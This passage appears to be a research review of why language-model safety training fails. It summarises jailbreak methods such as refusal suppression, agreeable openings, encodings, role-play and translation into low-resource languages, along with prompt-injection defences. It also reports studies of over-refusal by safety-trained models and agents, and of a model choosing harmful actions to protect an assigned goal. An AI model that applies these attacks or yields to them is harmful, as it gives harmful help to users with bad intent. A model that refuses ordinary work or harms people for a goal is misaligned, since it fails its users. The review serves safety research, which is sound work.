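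To see whether the models had missed the update, the researchers collected 121 written explanations of failures from 11 of them and used another AI model to classify the explanations. Ten of the 11 models acknowledged the update every time, but Llama-3.1-8B did so in 59 percent of its explanations. The paper's abstract omits this exception and reports that the models acknowledged the update in every case. In 76 percent of all explanations, the model said it would refuse that kind of action whatever the circumstances.

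Misunderstanding is an unlikely cause for those ten models. The evidence is weaker than evidence from activations would be, because a written explanation may not describe what produced the choice, and Ri and colleagues found that most swings in written reasoning have no effect on the outcome. If the explanations are accurate, the models had learned a rule that usually leads to the safe action and applied it where it no longer did. In that case, transfer failed in the models' judgment about when the rule applies, not in their ability to recognize the situation.

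Claude Sonnet 4.6 often failed for a different reason. In 14 of its 21 explanations, it rejected the update as fabricated or manipulative. Choi and Kwon consider this excessive suspicion, partly because Claude never reacted that way to the commonsense questions, but they acknowledge that a model trained to resist prompt injection has reason to distrust unverified text that pushes it toward a drastic action. A model that accepted every such update would do better on this test but might be easier to manipulate.

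Some of the answers the test treats as correct are also disputable. In one scenario, Claude refused to run a hidden process even though refusing meant losing a major research result. The test scored this as a failure, but a developer who wants its model never to act covertly would want the model to refuse.

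## Experiments that set helpfulness against harmlessness

A model that recognizes a harmful request may still answer it because its training also rewards helping. Researchers can test this by keeping the request the same and changing how strongly the rest of the message pushes the model to answer. If the conflict explanation is right, a stronger push should produce more harmful answers, and a model trained to resist the push will probably refuse more harmless requests.

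### The 2023 jailbreak experiments

Wei and colleagues started from the training objective in Ouyang and colleagues' work, which they say GPT-4 is based on. That objective combines a reward, a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a term that keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text. A refusal therefore has to gain more in safety than it loses on everything else.

An attacker can try to make refusing harder. One way is to ask the model to begin its reply agreeably, which makes a refusal unlikely to follow. Another is to forbid the usual wordings of a refusal, so the model can't refuse in its normal way without disobeying the user.

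The researchers tried 30 methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. These included attacks based on conflict, attacks based on poor transfer, combinations of both, and popular jailbreaks from the internet. The plain request and altered versions of some attacks served as controls. Half of the 32 requests in the main set came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half from Anthropic's own adversarial testing, so the developers already considered such requests harmful. The researchers then tried the three best attacks on 317 new requests, which GPT-4 had written and which both GPT-4 and Claude declined when asked plainly. They didn't look at this second set until they had collected the answers, and they graded every answer by hand.

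The table gives the percentage of the 32 requests that each model answered.

| What accompanied the request | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 |
| Rules against the usual wordings of a refusal | 25 | 16 |
| The same rules reversed | 0 | 0 |
| An instruction to open agreeably | 22 | 0 |
| An instruction to open with a neutral greeting | 6 | 0 |

Reversing the rules cut the number of requests that GPT-4 answered harmfully from 8 to none. The reversed rules encouraged apologies, which may have pushed the model toward refusal, but GPT-4 answered only one of the plain requests, so there were almost no harmful answers for that push to prevent. The evidence about openings is weaker. Changing the agreeable opening to a greeting cut the harmful answers from 7 to 2, but if the two runs were independent samples, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time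 in seven.

Claude v1.3 didn't answer any of the requests that came with an agreeable opening. The same conflict can evidently produce different results in two models, so the general form of the training objective doesn't determine the outcome.

The evidence for poor transfer came mainly from encoded requests. An attack that encoded both the request and the answer succeeded on 34 percent of requests with GPT-4 and 38 percent with Claude. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which apparently couldn't read the encoding, answered only 3 percent. But encoding only the request worked on 9 percent with GPT-4. Wei and colleagues interpret the extra effect of encoding the answer as a sign that the text a model has already written influences whether it refuses, which is also how the agreeable opening works. Even their clearest example of poor transfer may therefore have worked partly for another reason.

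The most successful attacks combined several types. The best one worked on 94 percent of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and 93 percent of the 317 new ones. For each of the 32 requests, at least one method worked on each model. These results show how weak the safeguards of 2023 were, but when a combined attack works, we can't tell which of its parts mattered. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm their explanations only indirectly, because they had no access to the models' training or internal activity.

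Claude refused every role-play jailbreak, probably because Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. It also refused a harmless request written in the same role-play form. Anthropic had apparently stopped one kind of harmful help partly by accepting that Claude would refuse more harmless requests.

### How a weighted reward moves the errors

The simplest way to train for both goals is to add them together with a weight:

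reward = helpfulness − w × harm

Suppose a model can only answer fully or refuse. An answer to a harmless user scores 1, an answer to someone who means harm scores −w, and a refusal scores 0. If a fraction p of the people who ask a question mean harm, answering it scores (1 − p) − w × p on average. The model should therefore answer when p is below 1 / (1 + w).

Now suppose 100 people ask each of four questions about cars. The numbers who mean harm are invented:

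- how car alarms work: 2
- which strategies work best for car thieves: 10
- how to open a locked car without the key: 30
- how to disable the tracker in someone else's car: 90

| Weight on harm (w) | Questions the model answers | Harmful users it helps | Harmless users it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alarms, thieves' strategies, locked car | 42 | 10 |
| 5 | Alarms, thieves' strategies | 12 | 80 |
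| 20 | Alarms | 2 | 170 |

Raising the weight from 1 to 20 prevents 40 cases of harmful help and adds 160 unnecessary refusals. Changing the weight can't reduce both kinds of error, because it only moves the threshold at which the model refuses.

Better information about users would reduce both, because a model that could tell the thieves from the novelists could refuse only the thieves. A model that can't tell them apart could give a partial answer. Suppose a general overview of thieves' methods is worth 0.6 to a harmless user and does a tenth of the harm of a full answer. With harm weighted at 20, the overview scores 0.9 × 0.6 − 20 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.34, which is better than a full answer (−1.1) or a refusal (0).

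### Reward models trained on one goal or both

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, looked for the conflict in reward models. They used preference data that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic, which has separate helpfulness and harmlessness parts. They trained 54 reward models from six small language models, some on one part of the data and some on both.

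One of their tests pairs unsafe requests with harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. A reward model should score the refusal higher for an unsafe request and the answer higher for a harmless one. The table gives the percentage it got right.

| Training data | Unsafe requests | Harmless requests that sound dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 11.5 | 91.4 |
| Harmlessness only | 98.7 | 5.8 |
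| Both | 86.1 | 63.9 |

A chat model trained with the harmlessness-only reward would learn to refuse nearly everything that sounds dangerous. Adding the helpfulness data corrects most of this, but the combined model still scores the refusal higher for more than a third of the harmless requests, and it does so for fewer of the unsafe ones than the harmlessness-only model.

Tanwar and Atanasova measured the loss across many tests by taking the cases that at least one single-goal model got right and counting how many the combined model also got right. The combined model got 62 percent of them right on harmlessness tests and 57 percent on helpfulness tests. It retained simple skills best, keeping 87 percent of the correct refusals of offensive requests but only about a quarter of the correct judgments on some tests where the worse answer looks helpful at first glance.

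This measure makes the combined model look worse than it is. One single-goal model rates almost any answer above a refusal and the other does the reverse, so between them they get nearly every case in the table right without telling safe requests from unsafe ones. The combined model has to tell them apart. Averaged over the two kinds of request, it is right 75 percent of the time, compared with about 52 percent for either single-goal model. Training on both goals made it better at this distinction, though it still made many errors in each direction.

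The stronger evidence of conflict comes from inside the networks. About half of the neurons most active for helpfulness or harmlessness were active for both, compared with 30 percent expected by chance. Switching off the shared neurons in the combined model lowered its accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off neurons specific to one goal lowered accuracy by about a point or less.

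The researchers then copied the shared neurons' activity from each single-goal model into the combined one. On harmlessness tests, copying from one model usually moved the combined model's accuracy in the opposite direction from copying from the other, while copying random neurons from either model usually moved it in the same direction. On helpfulness tests there was little difference. The two goals seem to compete for the same parts of these networks, but the networks were small, and a larger one might have room to keep the goals apart.

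### Conflicts presented to finished models

A reward model only scores answers, so researchers have also tested finished models, which write or choose answers. In *Conflicts Make Large Reasoning Models Vulnerable to Attacks*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) added explicit conflicts to harmful requests from five public test sets. Some conflicts were between two aims of a good assistant, and others were dilemmas in which every choice had a drawback.

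On one test set, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model in the Qwen family, gave harmful responses to 4 percent of plain requests. The rate rose to 49 percent when the prompts included conflicts between aims and to 42 percent when they included dilemmas. It returned to 4 percent when the researchers kept the format of the dilemma prompts but removed the dilemma. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 0 to 12 percent with conflicts and to 18 percent with dilemmas, though it was tested on only 50 requests. An automated judge graded the responses.

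Setting helpfulness against harmlessness succeeded in 52 percent of cases on QwQ-32B, and setting completeness against simplicity succeeded in 47 percent on the same test set. So the weakness isn't confined to one pair of values. Many instructions that put another aim before safety may have a similar effect, which fits Wei and colleagues' broader idea that following instructions competes with safety.

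Three small reasoning models with extra safety training resisted much better, with average rates at or below about 3 percent under both kinds of conflict. This is evidence against the claim that a conflict will always overcome a model's safety training. Liu and colleagues suggest that this protection may have somewhat reduced the models' general ability, but they didn't measure over-refusal. If these models also refuse many harmless requests, they may simply have the equivalent of a larger w.

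Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested whether a model weighs its goal against the harm needed to protect it. They paired each of 14 goals with each of 18 harmful actions. The stakes of the goals and harms ranged from short delays to 100 deaths. In all 252 combinations, the model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, could protect its goal only by taking the harmful action.

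They first asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms was more severe. From many such comparisons they gave each goal an importance score G and each harm a severity score H. They then predicted the model's choices with a simple sum:

log-odds of choosing the harm = a + b × G − c × H

This formula explained 56 percent of the variation in combinations left out of the fitting. Importance alone explained 23 percent and severity alone 30 percent. Letting the effect of a goal depend on the harm added only about 3 percentage points. A more important goal therefore tends to shift the model toward harm by a similar amount whether the harm is mild or severe, much as in the weighted reward. A firm prohibition would work differently, because no goal should make a prohibited action more likely. Much of the remaining 44 percent of the variation seems to come from how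 the model treats particular goals and harms.

The same conflicts produced very different rates of harmful action in different settings. The researchers wrote fictional scenarios for 94 of these conflicts. The model chose the harmful action in 48 percent of responses when it described its next step in a sentence, and in 74 percent when it had to call a tool. In a simulated mailbox where it had to find the relevant facts, the rate was 2.8 percent, but in 84 percent of those runs it neither did the harm nor refused. A low rate in such a test can mean that the model never reached the conflict. All of these results come from one model with goals assigned by the researchers, so they are weak evidence of how often a chatbot would harm someone to help a user.

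### Resisting pressure without telling good from bad

Making a model less willing to yield can also make it less useful. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, asked nine models questions with two possible answers, then asked again with a claim that experts or most people favored one of them. The favored answer was sometimes correct and sometimes wrong. The experiment produced 972,000 responses to such claims.

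On moral questions, strong misleading claims changed 37.1 percent of the models' correct answers, and strong helpful claims changed 36.8 percent of their wrong ones. Telling the models to judge independently of what others think reduced harmful changes to 16.3 percent, but it also reduced helpful ones to 17.2 percent. Asking the models to reason before answering raised both rates to about 51 percent. Both instructions changed how often the models yielded, but neither made them better at choosing when to yield.

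This symmetry has a simpler explanation, however. Before any pressure, the models' answers to the moral questions matched the test's answer key only 50.3 percent of the time, which is what guessing would produce. If a model can't tell which answer the key counts as correct, it can't distinguish helpful claims from misleading ones, since both contradict what it has just said. The study therefore doesn't show that models with sound moral judgment would yield equally to both kinds of claim.

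On factual questions, which the models answered correctly 69 percent of the time, they accepted 40.2 percent of helpful corrections and 31.8 percent of misleading ones. The instruction to judge independently made them more selective. We would expect this pattern from the weighted reward, because moving the threshold for accepting corrections reduces one kind of error but increases the other unless the model can tell helpful corrections from misleading ones. The models were also fairly old and included GPT-4o. Flattery involves a similar readiness to yield, and training on users' approval can encourage it.

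### Whether over-refusal has to rise

Stronger safety training often increases over-refusal. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) cites earlier findings that most safety-trained models refuse more harmless requests as they get better at refusing harmful ones, and ShallowDefend's training had the same side effect. A developer can therefore make a model look safer on a test of harmful requests just by making it refuse more. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) addresses this by measuring both over-refusal and help with harmful requests.

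But reducing one error doesn't have to increase the other. *Addition by Subtraction* tries to spread safety training more widely across a network, and reports a slight increase in over-refusal for Gemma-2-2B and none for the other models. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to surface cues, including harmless words and phrases that appear in the harmful requests used for training. Training that accounts for these cues gave a better balance between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless questions.

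If that account is right, some over-refusal is a learning error rather than a necessary result of making models safer. Llama-3-8B's refusal to answer the question about "strangle options" made no one safer, and teaching the model what the phrase means would reduce over-refusal even if the developer valued safety just as much.

OpenAI argues that models can avoid the trade-off by giving partial answers. Yuan and colleagues describe a user asking for the electrical details needed to set off a firework charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which was trained to either comply or refuse, gave full details when the request was worded like a technical problem. It refused to give the same information when slightly different wording sounded more like a request for instructions. If the first user meant harm and the second ran firework displays, o3's response was harmful in the first case and unhelpful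 in the second. Changing the weight on safety wouldn't fix this, because o3's decision depended on the wording.

Safe completion, the method OpenAI used for GPT-5, trains the model to judge what its answer would make possible. It multiplies the scores for helpfulness and safety, so helpfulness can't make up for a safety score of zero. If the scores were combined in a weighted sum, enough helpfulness could make up for any violation. The method also depends on a helpfulness score that gives refusals credit for clear explanations and safe alternatives. OpenAI describes its earlier method for GPT-4 as a way to trade off helpfulness and safety, while Yuan and colleagues present safe completion as a way to improve both.

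OpenAI's controlled comparison of safe-completion training and refusal training supports this. Outside reviewers compared the two models' answers to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behavior without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90 percent of the answers safe after safe-completion training and 87 percent after refusal training. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30 percent. Safe-completion training also produced a third fewer answers that they considered clearly unsafe. Because the reviewers used their own judgment, the improvement can't simply reflect a grading policy that favors partial answers.

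On 620 biology prompts, the controlled models were about equally safe, and the new training raised helpfulness by about half a point on a four-point scale. OpenAI also compared GPT-5 with o3 on these prompts. It found that 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. GPT-5 is a more capable model, so its training method may explain only part of that difference.

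The improvement wasn't uniform. In the controlled comparison, the new method did slightly worse than refusal training on openly malicious requests about illicit behavior, although Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably minor. Helpfulness on harmless prompts rose only a little, and OpenAI's automated helpfulness scores covered only safe answers. *ALTSTEER* (2026), by other researchers, applies the idea more cautiously. It keeps the same line between answering and refusing but tries to make the refusals more useful, with explanations and alternatives.

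Partial answers work best when a harmless user can do without the dangerous details. In the firework example, GPT-5 withheld the electrical values and suggested safety standards, manufacturers' data and certified equipment. That would be enough for someone curious about how displays work, and a professional could probably find the values in the data sheet. A professional who needs the calculation still gets a refusal, because the same numbers would help someone build a bomb.

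## Tests of whether safety training transfers to unfamiliar inputs

Wei and colleagues' transfer explanation predicts that a model can fail on unfamiliar kinds of request even after its developer has settled how it should weigh helpfulness against safety. The main test of this explanation is to translate the same request into languages in which the model probably had very different amounts of safety training.

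### Two sets of inputs

The explanation predicts that a model will give harmful help on inputs that it understands well enough to answer usefully but on which its safety training doesn't work. Safety training can also work on inputs it didn't include, if they are close enough to the training examples for the lesson to carry over.

Suppose a model can answer questions in 20 languages and its safety training works in 15 of them. Its successor can answer in 60 languages, and its safety training works in 30. The developer has doubled the coverage, but the gap has grown from 5 languages to 30.

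In its simplest form, the explanation makes three predictions. A model should be safest in the language with the most safety training, which for most developers is English. It should also be fairly safe in a language it handles very poorly, because it can't write a useful answer. And on inputs that safety training doesn't transfer to, the model should behave as it did before that training.

The evidence that the gap widens as models become more capable is mixed. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of models that read both images and text, found that larger and newer models were safer on average. But they improved more in high-resource languages, those with plenty of training text, so the safety gap between languages grew. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that the rate of unsafe answers in Google's Gemma 3 family rose from 6.2 percent in the smallest model to 14.5 percent in the largest. The test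 didn't vary how familiar the requests were, so it doesn't show whether the rise came from poor transfer. The larger model often gave an ethical warning and then the harmful content in full, which looks more like the result of conflicting training goals.

### What happens outside English

In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. This raised the attack success rate against GPT-4 from under 1 percent to 79 percent, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). A year later, Deng and colleagues found that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when the user wasn't attacking the model.

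Later work mostly supports this. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and found a persistent safety gap between languages. Mixing languages within a request also weakened safeguards. In one of the studies, such requests bypassed them 67 percent of the time on GPT-3.5 and 40 percent of the time on GPT-4. Many people in Africa mix languages in ordinary conversation, so they could run into this weakness without trying.

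Experiments that control how models are trained give better evidence of cause than tests of finished products. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that safety training in English alone didn't make models safe in other languages, even for the same categories of harm. The training carried over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) trained two models in high-resource languages only. On one multilingual test, attacks succeeded 1.16 percent of the time against Gemma-2-9B and 5.88 percent against Qwen3-8B, but the rate for Qwen3-8B was 23.39 percent on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in ten languages. Adding training text in other languages made the transfer more stable, as the explanation predicts.

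Lemofouet and colleagues, however, trace much of the problem to pretraining. A model that has seen little Hausa may not connect a harmful request in Hausa with what it learned about such requests in English. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found only a weak connection inside the models it examined, though the evidence is correlational. On this account, a model that learned more Hausa could become safer in Hausa. The simplest form of the explanation predicts instead that the model would become more dangerous until someone added safety training. Both effects could occur, with the risk highest in languages a model knows well enough to answer harmful requests but too poorly to apply its English safety training.

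Training a model on a new language can also weaken its existing safeguards. The review cites experiments by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which this happened with new or invented languages, even though all the training examples were harmless.

### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

A raw failure rate can't show why a model did worse in Swahili than in English. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separated several possible reasons with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Examiners use it to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is from the same set of answers. Here the students are language models, the questions are harmful prompts, and a safe answer counts as correct:

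P(safe) = σ( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

Here σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e^−x), the function that probes also use to produce a probability. In the first bracket, θ is the model's general safety, and δ adjusts that for how the model does in a particular language. The second bracket is the difficulty of responding safely, where β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the difficulty the language adds for every model and prompt, and τ is the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. The multiplier α is larger for prompts that separate safe models from unsafe ones more sharply.

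In an invented example, α is 1, δ is 0, and a model with θ = 2 receives a prompt with β = 0.5 in English. The difference between θ and β is 1.5, so the chance of a safe answer is 82 percent. In Swahili, a γ of 0.5 lowers the chance to 73 percent. If the prompt also has a τ of 2 in Swahili, the chance falls to 27 percent. Most of the drop then comes from this particular prompt in Swahili rather than from Swahili in general.

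The data alone can't determine these values. If every prompt is harder in Swahili, either a single increase in γ or an increase in τ for each prompt could explain it. The researchers therefore chose 40 anchor prompts whose difficulty changed least between languages and held their τ close to zero. They also assumed that most other values of τ were small unless the data showed otherwise. They used English as the reference language and set its γ, δ and τ to zero.

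The researchers fitted the formula to 1.9 million answers from 16 models in the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. Many were small or fast versions, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers ran most models at four randomness settings, which gave 61 configurations, and each configuration answered MultiJail's 315 prompts ten times in each of ten languages. GPT-5.2 graded the answers as safe or unsafe. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 300 answers, and one agreed with 93 percent of the grades and the other with 97 percent.

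The prompt-specific gaps were most common in the languages with the least text. After allowing for the general effect of the language, 44 percent of the prompts outside the anchor set were harder in Javanese than in English. The share was 34 percent in Swahili and between 17 and 27 percent in the other seven languages. Poor transfer would produce this pattern, but some of the largest gaps came from translation errors. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car became one about warming it up, so answering it may not be a failure. Overall, though, translation quality explained only about 1 percent of the variation in τ.

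Much safety behavior carries over between languages. When Zhang and colleagues left one language out of the fitting, the formula could still use each model's general safety and each prompt's difficulty. Given one safe and one unsafe answer in the missing language, it gave the safe one the higher probability of being safe 87.5 percent of the time. That would be hard if models learned safety separately in each language. Research on models' internal activity also suggests a partly shared mechanism. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that a refusal direction taken from a language with working safeguards usually affected refusals in other languages, but one taken from a language with very weak safeguards didn't do so reliably.

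### Models that are least safe in English

Surprisingly, 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English. These were all 16 configurations of Grok, all 4 of DeepSeek and 2 of the 5 of Claude. Configurations of the same model behave much alike, so the number of models matters more. When Zhang and colleagues counted each model once, 6 of the 16 models showed this pattern. Across its configurations, Grok gave unsafe answers 22.0 percent of the time in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali. For the Grok versions that don't reason before answering, the rates were 35.4 and 18.8 percent.

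Grok may have been safer in Bengali partly because it understood less. Zhang and colleagues used another AI model to look for signs of incomprehension in Grok's answers in English and three low-resource languages, and found them in 2.2 percent. Removing those answers changed the failure rates by less than a percentage point. But the check counted any refusal of a harmful request as understanding, so it would have missed cases where Grok recognized one alarming word and refused without following the rest.

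The researchers repeated the analysis on XSafety, another multilingual test, and again found 22 configurations that did worst in English, this time out of 53. They take this as confirmation, but eight GPT configurations had joined the group and eight Grok configurations had left it, so which models do worst in English evidently depends partly on the prompts.

The reversal contradicts the first prediction if English is the language with the most safety training, but that may not be true for DeepSeek, a Chinese company. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier finding that DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 were more vulnerable in English than in Chinese. More safety training in Chinese could explain that finding, but not why English also did worse than Javanese.

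Zhang and colleagues don't know the mechanism, but they suggest that the companies may have aimed for different balances of helpfulness and safety. Conflict between these two goals could also play a part. Models follow instructions less reliably in low-resource languages, which may weaken their tendency to give a helpful answer as well as their safeguards. The failure rate would then depend on which weakens more, and could rise or fall from one language to another.

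### The expected drop in West African languages

Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused harmful prompts less often in four West African languages than in English, as earlier studies would predict. He sent the model 14 prompts in each of the four languages, along with English versions. It refused about 90 percent of the prompts in English, 55 percent in Yoruba, 50 percent in Igbo, 40 percent in Hausa and 35 percent in Igala. Of the four West African languages, Yoruba has the most text online and Igala the least. With only 14 prompts per language, one answer changes the rate by about 7 percentage points, so the order of the languages is uncertain.

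The design probably exaggerates the drop. The English prompts were blunt requests, while those in the other languages were framed as stories, traditional medicine or historical research, which can weaken a refusal in any language. Faruna argues that language was the main factor, but without the same framing in English, readers can't separate the effect of language from that of framing. His software also detected refusals by searching for English phrases such as "I cannot", so it would usually have counted a refusal written entirely in Hausa as compliance unless the answer was under 20 words long.

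The benchmark is consistent with the reversal. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also among the 16 models in the larger study, and it wasn't one of the worst in English. The drop may occur in Gemini but not in Grok. Running Faruna's prompts on both models, with the same wrapping in every language and speakers of each language grading the answers, would show how much of the 35-to-55-point drop is due to language.

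### Combinations of familiar features

An input can also be unfamiliar because it combines features that appeared only separately in training. Ten unusual features can form 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, far more than a developer would normally cover in training examples. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) tested such combinations on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They report that the attack success rate rose from 14.3 percent with one feature to 71.4 percent with three, and present this as evidence that safety training transfers poorly.

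The evidence is thin. The test used 70 prompts, but the published rates are shares of seven harm categories, so the increase is from one category to five. Two features together did as well as all three, but the researchers report a separate result for only one feature, so the other feature in that pair might have worked just as well alone. Shida and colleagues, who work at a security company, also argue that the combination overloads the model's reasoning. That would be a different cause from unfamiliarity, and training on more combinations might not fix it. Some features also made the request look legitimate, which fits the conflict explanation.

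Safety filters also do worse on new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten filters on 1,300 prompts from public tests and 145 new ones. All ten were less accurate on the new prompts, by 6.3 to 57.2 percentage points, and the filter with the best overall accuracy lost the most. A drop that large suggests the filter had learned features of the public tests, though the new prompts may have been harder.

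### Agents that learned the wrong cues

Training can also change how a model responds to inputs it was never meant to affect. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) studied agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. They compared ordinary versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with versions trained to resist prompt injection. The training methods were StruQ, which teaches a model to separate instructions from data, and SecAlign, which trains it on pairs of better and worse responses.

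One test used 97 harmless office, banking and travel tasks. The ordinary models failed at the first step about 3 percent of the time, and the defended ones 47 to 77 percent. For example, when the task was to find a quarterly report in a folder, a SecAlign model responded that it couldn't access files, although it had a tool for doing so. StruQ models mostly produced commands that the software couldn't read.

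Many of these failures were temporary because the software let the agent try again. Llama-3 with StruQ failed 77 percent of first steps but still completed 80.4 percent of the tasks, compared with 86.6 percent for the ordinary version. Mistral with SecAlign didn't recover, and its completion rate fell from 50.5 to 1.0 percent. Meta's version of SecAlign, on the slightly newer Llama 3.1, failed only 5.2 percent of first steps, so the damage isn't inevitable.

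At the first step the agents hadn't yet read any outside text, so suspicious words in a web page or file can't have caused these failures. The evidence for trigger words comes from a separate test with 289 attacks and 61 harmless technical documents that contained words like "bypass" and "override". Many of the attacks used indirect wording or encoding to avoid obvious trigger words. Ordinary Llama-3 refused 82.7 percent of the attacks and none of the harmless documents. With StruQ it refused 37.4 percent of the attacks and 70.5 percent of the harmless documents, and with SecAlign it refused 26.7 percent of the attacks and 24.6 percent of the harmless documents.

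The transfer explanation predicts that the models would miss the disguised attacks, since the training examples contained more obvious ones. The rest of the result contradicts the simplest form of that explanation. Before the defense training, Llama-3 refused none of the harmless documents and handled almost every first step correctly. If the training hadn't affected how it handled those inputs, this behavior should have continued. Instead, the models seem to have learned cues that miss disguised attacks and also appear in ordinary work. Adding more attacks to the training data could improve detection, but the models would also need examples of harmless documents and tool use to learn when to proceed.

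## Proofs and experiments on inherent adversarial weakness

If models fail because they learned the wrong cues, better training examples should help. According to the inherent-vulnerability explanation, better examples can make failures rarer but can't eliminate them, because a neural network trained by present methods will always have some inputs that produce unwanted outputs. The evidence comes from mathematical proofs, whose conclusions depend on their assumptions, and from experiments on networks much simpler than commercial chatbots.

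### From image classifiers to language models

The idea that neural networks are inherently open to adversarial attack comes from research on image classifiers, which are networks that label pictures. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2014 that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel a picture. Gorton and Lewis note in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) that such altered inputs, called adversarial examples, exist for essentially all neural networks. A picture altered to fool one classifier often fools another that was trained separately. The main defense is adversarial training, which means training the network on altered pictures with the correct labels. It takes a lot of computation and makes the network less accurate on ordinary pictures. After more than a decade, researchers still don't agree on what causes the weakness.

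Language models are harder to attack than image classifiers in some ways and easier in others. An attacker can brighten a pixel by 1 percent but has to add or replace whole tokens in a prompt, which makes an automated search harder and the change easier to see. However, a prompt can include any amount of extra text, such as a story or an argument, while an altered picture has to look the same as the original. The errors also differ, in that a fooled classifier gives the wrong label, while a language model often identifies a request as harmful and answers anyway. Because of these differences, the history of image classifiers gives reason to suspect that language models have a lasting weakness but doesn't prove it.

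### How a prompt shifts the odds

Wolf and colleagues tried to prove such a weakness for language models directly. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, gives each sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behavior, such as politeness. It treats the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P(text) = α · P₋(text) + (1 − α) · P₊(text)

P₋ is the ill-behaved component, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before anyone has typed anything. It may help to imagine that two groups of people wrote the training text and that the model has to work out from a prompt which group's writing it is continuing. By Bayes' rule, the prompt changes the odds as follows:

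odds of P₋ after the prompt = α / (1 − α) × P₋(prompt) / P₊(prompt)

If a sentence is 1.65 times as likely to come from P₋ as from P₊, it multiplies the odds by 1.65. The natural logarithm of 1.65 is 0.5, so the sentence provides 0.5 nats of evidence. Wolf and colleagues assume that sentences drawn from P₋ provide at least some fixed amount of evidence on average, however many sentences came before. If that amount is d, then after n such sentences

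log-odds of P₋ = ln( α / (1 − α) ) + n × d

If α is one in a million and each sentence provides 0.5 nats, the odds are about even after 28 sentences, because the natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8.

| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the ill-behaved component (percent) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.015 |
| 20 | 2.2 |
| 28 | 55 |
| 40 | 99.8 |

A tester who stopped after 10 sentences would see almost no sign of trouble. The theorem requires a little more than even odds. It guarantees that some prompt of at most (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / d sentences brings the expected score of the model's next sentence to within ε of the ill-behaved component's level, or lower. With ε at 0.1, the limit is about 35 sentences in this example.

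The length of the prompt an attacker needs depends on the logarithm of α, so making the ill-behaved component a thousand times rarer adds only 14 sentences. Best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers and a reward model picks the best, also adds only 14 sentences when N is 1,000. A system prompt that encourages good behavior provides evidence for P₊, and the attacker needs extra text in proportion to the length of that system prompt. The model's own refusals during a conversation have a similar effect. An attacker who works through many turns therefore has to write more to be sure of success than an attacker who puts everything in a single message.

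### The test on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. Nobody can extract the ill-behaved component from a real model, so as a stand-in they trained a copy of the model to express an unwanted behavior, such as being disagreeable or holding anti-immigration views. They then prompted the original model with sentences the copy had written.

The original model began to behave like the copy after about three sentences, close to what the theory predicted from the measured values. Meta's default system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. Across their Llama experiments, the researchers estimated that each sentence provided 5 to 20 nats of evidence, far more than the 0.5 in the example above. With 5 nats per sentence and α still at one in a million, three sentences would be enough.

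The evidence per sentence was about five times smaller in the base model. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning may make an unwanted behavior both rarer and more distinct from everything else the model does, so that less text is needed to bring it out.

The experiment shows that the mechanism can work in a real chat model. It is weaker evidence about dangerous requests, because a model can express an opinion in one sentence and without special knowledge.

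### How well the assumptions hold

The mixture assumption is easy to accept on its own, because anyone can divide a model's training text into two groups of sources. But the theorem also requires the ill-behaved component to keep behaving badly after every possible prompt, and text to keep providing evidence of that component. Training on recovery examples like those of Qi and colleagues could weaken the second condition. The well-behaved component would then also produce harmful openings before refusing, so a harmful opening would be weaker evidence of what comes next. With less evidence per sentence, the prompt that the theorem guarantees would get longer, though nobody has measured by how much.

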